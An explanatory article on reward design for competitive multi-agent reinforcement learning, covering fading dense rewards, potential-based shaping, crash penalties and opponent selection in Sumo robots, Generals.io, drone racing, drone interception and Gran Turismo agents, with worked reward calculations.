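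### Fading out a dense reward

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoid and four-legged robots in four contests in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). In Sumo, each robot tried to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. The winner received 1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both received −1,000 in a draw. A race between two robots used the same rewards, with −1,000 for both if neither reached its goal.

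Punishing a draw as heavily as a loss gives a weak agent a reason to attack. Suppose an attack wins with probability q and otherwise loses, so that its expected reward is

1,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 2,000q − 1,000

If a draw were worth 0, attacking would be worthwhile only when q was above 0.5. With a draw at −1,000, any chance of winning makes it worthwhile. However, the game is no longer zero-sum, because both players receive the penalty in a draw.

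An untrained robot still has almost no chance of winning, so Bansal and colleagues began with a dense reward for basic skills such as standing, walking forward and moving towards the goal. They then faded it out:

reward = α × dense reward + (1 − α) × result of the contest

The robots were rewarded for the result of a match only on its last step. They also received a dense reward, whose weight α fell steadily to 0 over 500 training iterations, or 1,000 in a penalty shootout. This period made up only about 10–15% of their training, and for the rest they were rewarded for the result alone.

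Agents that received the full dense reward and the result throughout training lost to the first group by a clear margin. In Sumo, they learned to stand up and move to the centre of the ring. In the shootout, the kicker learned to carry the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and the defender learned to stand but not to defend.

The size of the standing bonus helps explain the Sumo result. A humanoid received 5 for each step on which it stood, and the discount factor was 0.995, so standing forever had a return of 5/0.005 = 1,000, the same as an immediate win. Ignoring the smaller terms for effort and position, a robot that stood for 500 steps and then drew had a return of about 837. A robot that stood until it won had a return of 1,000, whenever the win came, which was only 163 more than the draw. Without the bonus, the same draw would have a return of about −82, and a win after 100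 steps about 606.

The choice of opponents also affected what the robots learned. When two robots trained only against each other's latest version, one often got ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew opponents from older versions as well. In Sumo, they compared four ranges of opponent versions by training robots with each range and then playing those robots against each other.

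| Opponents during training | Humanoid win rate | Four-legged win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half of versions | 63% | 36% |
| All past versions | 35% | 50% |

Bansal and colleagues suspect that training against very early versions of the opponent helped the four-legged robot because even a randomly moving four-legged robot is a good opponent in a small ring. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns little from beating it.

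### Shaping compared with longer training

Potential-based shaping should avoid the problem with the standing bonus, since it leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much it helps in a strategy game. Two players spread armies across a grid, seeing only cells near their own territory, and the first to capture the other's base wins. An earlier agent for this game used potential-based shaping and won 71.9% of games against a version trained without it. According to the agent's designers, self-play without shaping had settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit.

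In the new comparison, four training runs used only the result of the game, 1 or −1, as the reward, and four added a potential with two parts, one comparing the players' armies and the other their land. Each part ranged from −0.3 to 0.3. The army part reached its maximum when the player had 60% more army than its opponent, and the land part when the player had 30% more land.

A player with both advantages has a potential of 0.6. The discount factor was 1, so a player that started level has collected a total of 0.6 in shaping rewards by the time it has both. The potential returns to 0 when the game ends, so the reward on the last move from this position is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for a win and −1 − 0.6 = −1.6 for a loss. The total rewards for the game are still 1 and −1, but the agent receives feedback hundreds of turns earlier.

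Straka and colleagues measured strength in Elo points, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. After 24 hours of training, the shaped agents led by 150 points on average, which predicts a win rate of about 70%. This is close to the earlier agent's 71.9% (163 points). After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to about 90 points, or a predicted win rate of 63%.

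Individual results varied widely around the average. Straka and colleagues matched each shaped run with an unshaped run that had the same random seed. All four shaped runs were ahead after 24 hours. By the end, two pairs were level, and in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. With only four pairs, the decline is weak evidence that shaping stops mattering with more training.

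The final agent's reward depended only on wins and losses. It trained for seven days on four graphics processors and played about ten times as many turns as the agents in the comparison. It came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings on the game's public server and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. Shaping was unnecessary at that scale. Straka and colleagues expect that the advantage of shaping would have continued to shrink with more training, but a shaped agent with the same training might still have been stronger.

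The final agent did need help at the start, because the bases in the full game are at least 17 steps apart and a player that moves at random rarely captures the other's base. Training therefore began with bases 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance over five stages. The agent moved to the next stage once it had won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent. Like the fading reward, this gave the agent early successes to learn from, but without changing the reward. This method requires a game that the designer can make easier.

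A pure win-or-lose reward has worked less well elsewhere. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose energy use, tyres and pit stops lap by lap. They report that rewarding only wins made training unstable, gave too little feedback and led agents to focus on interfering with each other. They instead subtracted the time gap to the opponent after each lap, so an agent in front gained reward, and added a bonus for winning.

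Fieni and colleagues say that the new reward makes the game non-zero-sum, but the two cars' rewards add up to the same total in every race with a winner, because one car's gap is always the negative of the other's and only the winner receives the bonus. An agent still gains as much by slowing its opponent by one second as by going one second faster. The new reward gives more frequent feedback but does not remove the incentive to interfere.

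### Racing for the lead

In a race between physical machines, a crash can cost far more than a lost game. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of small drones to race through a series of gates, with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while leading | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while leading | 50 |
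| Crash that ends the flight | −2 |
| Each step in contact with something, without such a crash | −0.1 |

Another small penalty discouraged fast rotation. Pasumarti and colleagues call the overall reward sparse, and it has no term for speed or for flying towards a gate. But a drone receives 5 for each gate it passes, even when it is losing, so it gets useful feedback long before it can win a race.

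They compared this reward with the usual one for drone racing, which rewards the drone at every step for how much closer it has come to the next gate. With each reward, they trained one drone alone and another against an opponent. The drone that trained against an opponent with the progress reward also received a reward for overtaking. Each pair of methods then raced 50 times in simulation on each of four tracks, which were two layouts, each with and without obstacles.

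The drone trained with the sparse reward against an opponent won 91.17% of its races on average. Against the drone trained alone for progress, it won all 50 races on the figure-of-eight layout without obstacles and 42 of 50 on the more complex one. Its weakest results came on the figure of eight, where it won 62% of races against the sparse drone trained alone and 66% against the progress drone trained with an opponent. The average implies that it won about 98% in the other eight pairings, most of which were on tracks with obstacles. Some rivals could not complete a lap on those tracks, so the average partly reflects weak opposition.

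The drones trained alone also flew the tracks without an opponent. The table shows how many of 50 three-lap flights they completed.

| Track | Progress reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex layout | 98% | 94% |
| Complex layout with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

The progress reward produced faster laps on the clear tracks but failed completely around obstacles, because a drone had to move away from the next gate before it could reach it. Suppose the gate is 3 metres away and an obstacle is 1 metre ahead. Flying straight at the obstacle earns 1 for progress before the crash. To go round, the drone must first move 1 metre further from the gate, which costs 1. If it gets round with probability q and otherwise crashes at that point, the detour earns

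3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

If we ignore the crash penalty, this is better than flying into the obstacle only when q is above 0.5. An untrained drone rarely gets round the obstacle, so it learns to keep flying straight or to stop just short of it. Potential-based shaping would not have this effect because its total does not depend on where the flight ends, whereas the progress reward lets the drone keep whatever it gained before crashing.

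On the complex layout with obstacles, the progress drone hit no gates or obstacles in 50 flights but never completed a lap. It must have failed in another way, such as stopping or leaving the permitted area.

The sparse reward does not penalise detours, but on the hardest track the drone trained alone with it also failed every time. The drone trained against an opponent, with a sparse reward of the same form, succeeded there. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that competition led the drones to discover a wider range of behaviours.

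### Why a penalty of 2 was enough

The crash penalty was P = 2, less than half the reward for passing one gate while behind. It could be this small because a crash also ended the flight. Both layouts have six gate passages per lap, so a drone that leads throughout earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 per lap before discounting. If it crashes at the start of such a lap, it loses that 110 plus the penalty of 2, so P is less than 2% of the loss. The size of P alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a reward discourages crashing.

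The opponent affects how much risk is worth taking. A drone that stays behind for a whole lap earns only 30. Suppose it can attempt a dangerous overtaking move at the start of the lap, which gives it the lead for the whole lap with probability q and otherwise ends in a crash. Over that lap, the move pays if

110q − 2(1 − q) > 30

or when q is above about 0.29. The trailing drone would therefore accept up to a 71% chance of crashing. If its opponent has already crashed, the drone receives the leader's rewards without taking any such risk.

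The trained drone accordingly flew faster while its opponent was still racing. On the complex layout, it averaged 5.9 metres per second against a competing opponent and 5.3 after the opponent had crashed, and its top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second. A designer who tested it only in solo flight would have underestimated how much risk it took in a race.

The reward also encouraged each drone to obstruct the other. In one real flight, a drone with a narrow lead took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. Keeping the lead doubled the drone's reward at each gate, though it received no direct reward for the rival's crash.

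The sparse drone crashed more often against an unfamiliar opponent. In real flights on the figure of eight, it raced three times against the drone trained for progress and overtaking, which had consistently lost to its other opponents. All three races ended in a draw. The sparse drone crashed twice while it had a clear lead and once at the start, when both drones rushed towards the same gate. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the crashes to opponent behaviour that the drone had not met in training, and they suggest training with more random variation. Three races are too few to estimate a crash rate, but they show that a drone that can beat a strong opponent may still crash against a weak one.

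### When the opponent exploits a penalty

In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026), a team of simulated drones carrying nets chased another drone inside a rectangular arena. Any drone that left the arena or hit the ground received a penalty of 30, and the pursuers received a reward of 10 for catching the target. The target soon learned to exploit the pursuers' caution by flying close to the walls, which they avoided.

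These rewards made the walls a good refuge for the target. Smaller reward terms aside, a pursuer gained from following the target towards a wall only if it caught the target more than three times as often as it crashed. Gavin and Bronz gave the target its own penalty, which grew exponentially as it approached the walls, rather than lowering the pursuers' penalty.

The crash penalty of 30 also had to exceed the target's loss of 10 for being caught. If the penalty had been only 2, a cornered target could have reduced its loss by flying into the ground. Gavin and Bronz gave neither side a reward when the other crashed, to discourage drones from forcing each other to crash.

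They penalized two kinds of collision between drones differently. If the bodies of a pursuer and the target touched, both drones received a penalty of 0.1 and the episode continued, so the pursuers could gradually learn to make the catch with the net alone. A collision between two pursuers carried a penalty of 10 and ended the episode. Gavin and Bronz had found that the pursuers took longer to learn to spread out when the penalty for these collisions was milder. The two penalties probably differ because a pursuer has to get close to the target to catch it but rarely needs to be close to another pursuer.

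Half the training episodes used older opponents, to prevent either side from adapting only to its latest opponent. The algorithm chose difficult ones more often, with a weight of (1 − score)², where the score measures how well the learning side does against that opponent. An opponent with a score of 0.1 appeared 81 times as often as one with a score of 0.9. Opponents that often crashed by themselves appeared rarely because the learning side scored high against them.

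### Staged collisions and varied opponents

Learning to fly fast and avoid other drones at the same time is difficult because early collisions end most flights before the agent learns much about the track. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) introduced these problems in stages for races between up to four drones. At first, the opponents were invisible and the learning drone could fly through them. Once it could race alone, the opponents became visible and solid. The gates also began at twice their normal size and shrank during training.

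Even in the later stages, a random 10% of collisions between drones did not end the episode, though every collision still brought the penalty. This let the drone practice recovering from contact and was realistic, since real drones sometimes survive minor collisions.

Three quarters of the time, the learning drone faced earlier versions of itself, with recent versions more likely. Otherwise, its opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had trained alone and ignored other drones. The other 16 were saved at different stages from a group of four drones that trained together.

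Drones that trained only with each other learned habits that did not carry over to new opponents. They almost never collided within the group because each had learned a different line around the track. When Geles and colleagues raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. In the crash game, the policy that always goes also does badly when both cars use it.

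Drones trained alone did much worse. In races between four copies, they all chose the same line and had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. Averaged over races with one to eight copies, their crash rate was 77.99%, compared with 23.30% for the drones trained against varied opponents. This comparison does not isolate the effect of varied opponents, because the drones trained alone had never seen another drone or received a penalty for hitting one.

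Training only against past versions of the same drone is a closer comparison. With four copies in a race, this method and training against the varied pool both gave about 90% race completion. Training against the varied pool worked better in more crowded races, but the completion rate still fell to 56% with eight drones, twice as many as in training.

In 64,000 simulated four-drone races with mixed opponents, the drones trained alone took the largest share of first places but failed to finish most of their races. Counting only wins would have favoured these reckless drones. The drones trained against varied opponents finished more often than any others and averaged 4.96 seconds per lap instead of 4.93.

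### Safety without explicit constraints

Geles and colleagues suggest that drones can learn safe behaviour through self-play "without explicit safety constraints". Their training has no separate limit on the crash rate and no safety filter. But the reward contains explicit penalties for getting close to another drone and for hitting one. The penalty at each step for being close is

(1 + 0.01 × speed) × exp(−7 × (distance − 0.1) / 0.1)

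with distance in metres and speed in metres per second. It applies only within 0.2 metres of another drone, and a distance of 0.1 metres counts as a collision. At a typical speed of 15 metres per second, the penalty is about 0.001 at 0.2 metres, 0.035 at 0.15 metres and 1.15 at the point of contact. The drone earns about 0.3 per step for progress at that speed, so the penalty outweighs progress only in the last few centimetres.

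A collision with another drone brings a final penalty of about the same size, P = 1.15. As in the two-drone race, most of the lost return comes from the end of the episode. With γ = 0.985, future progress at 0.3 per step is worth about 20, so a collision that ends the flight reduces the return by about 21.

In a test of the proximity weight, set at 0.01 in the formula, lower values made the drones fly faster but take more risks, and higher values made them safer but slower. At 0.01, four copies completed over 89% of the race on average. Even a weight of 0 would leave a penalty of 1 for a collision, so the test does not show how the drones would fly without any penalty. The drones learned how to avoid each other through self-play, but part of their incentive to do so came from the designers' penalties.

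The reward also helps explain the results against a human pilot. In five real races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, the drone finished every race, while Schaepper completed 53.33% of the distance on average. Both had finished all their solo time trials. The drone's best race time was 16.28 seconds and Schaepper's was 17.09. They collided once. Geles and colleagues observed that Schaepper was usually behind and took more risks to catch up, whereas the drone kept the same safety margins whether it was ahead or behind.

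The drone had little reason to take such risks. In training with four drones, moving up one place added 0.0025 to its reward at each step, or about 0.17 in total after discounting. Since a crash reduced the reward by about 21, gaining a place justified a crash risk of less than 1%. In the two-drone study, taking the lead for a lap could justify a risk of 71%. The safety margins of the drone and the human pilot may therefore differ because of how much each had to gain by winning, as well as how the drone was trained.

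### Between timid and reckless driving

Designers of racing agents for the Gran Turismo video games have had to make similar choices about collisions. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that learned to race against some of the world's best players. Its designers first rewarded it for progress along the track. If the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, because following earned large rewards without risking a collision.

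Sony AI added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. The penalty prevented the agent from earning unlimited reward by repeatedly letting a car past and overtaking it, but it also gave the agent a reason to block other cars or push them aside. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, the agents drove this way in an internal test shortly before their first public event. The test drivers warned that the agents would be thrown out of a real event.

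Penalising collisions fairly was difficult because the game reported contact between cars but not who had caused it. Race officials decide who is at fault case by case. Wurman and colleagues tried to write rules that assigned blame, but officials and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive, possibly because an agent has no incentive to avoid contact for which it won't be blamed.

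For the final races, Wurman and colleagues penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, and added larger penalties for contact that was probably its fault. The penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a collision at a difference of 10 metres per second drew a penalty 100 times as large as one at 1 metre per second. These squared penalties made the value estimates unstable, so they had to clip the gradients.

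On the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, the agent still collided too often. Raising the penalty for every collision made it "very timid". When another driver's mistake can cause a collision, the surest way to avoid the penalty is to stay away from other cars, which also means not overtaking. Wurman and colleagues instead added a penalty for contact that the agent could more easily have avoided, such as hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight. This discouraged bad driving without penalizing close racing as heavily.

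Versions trained without some or all of the collision penalties drove more aggressively, and officials and test drivers judged them much too unsporting.

The choice of opponents had a similar effect. An agent that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. Training against copies of itself also prepared the agent poorly for racing people. A human driver may brake slightly earlier than a copy would, and an agent that has not learned to allow for this will hit the car in front and receive a penalty. Wurman and colleagues trained their agent against a mixture of built-in drivers and agents from earlier experiments.

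In July 2021, a team of four human players beat four copies of the agent by 86 points to 70. After changes to the training, the rewards, the network and the opponents, the agents won a rematch in October by 104 to 52. At Sarthe, they still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human players received one penalty and two warnings.

Later agents have kept most of this design. The reward in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) includes a fixed penalty for any contact with another car, a penalty that grows with the square of the difference in speed, and a reward for overtaking. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the baseline version of GT Sophy has a constant collision penalty and a more complex one based on an attempt to determine fault. The study's automatically generated rewards covered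 progress, collisions, leaving the track and passing, the same broad categories as the hand-designed baseline.
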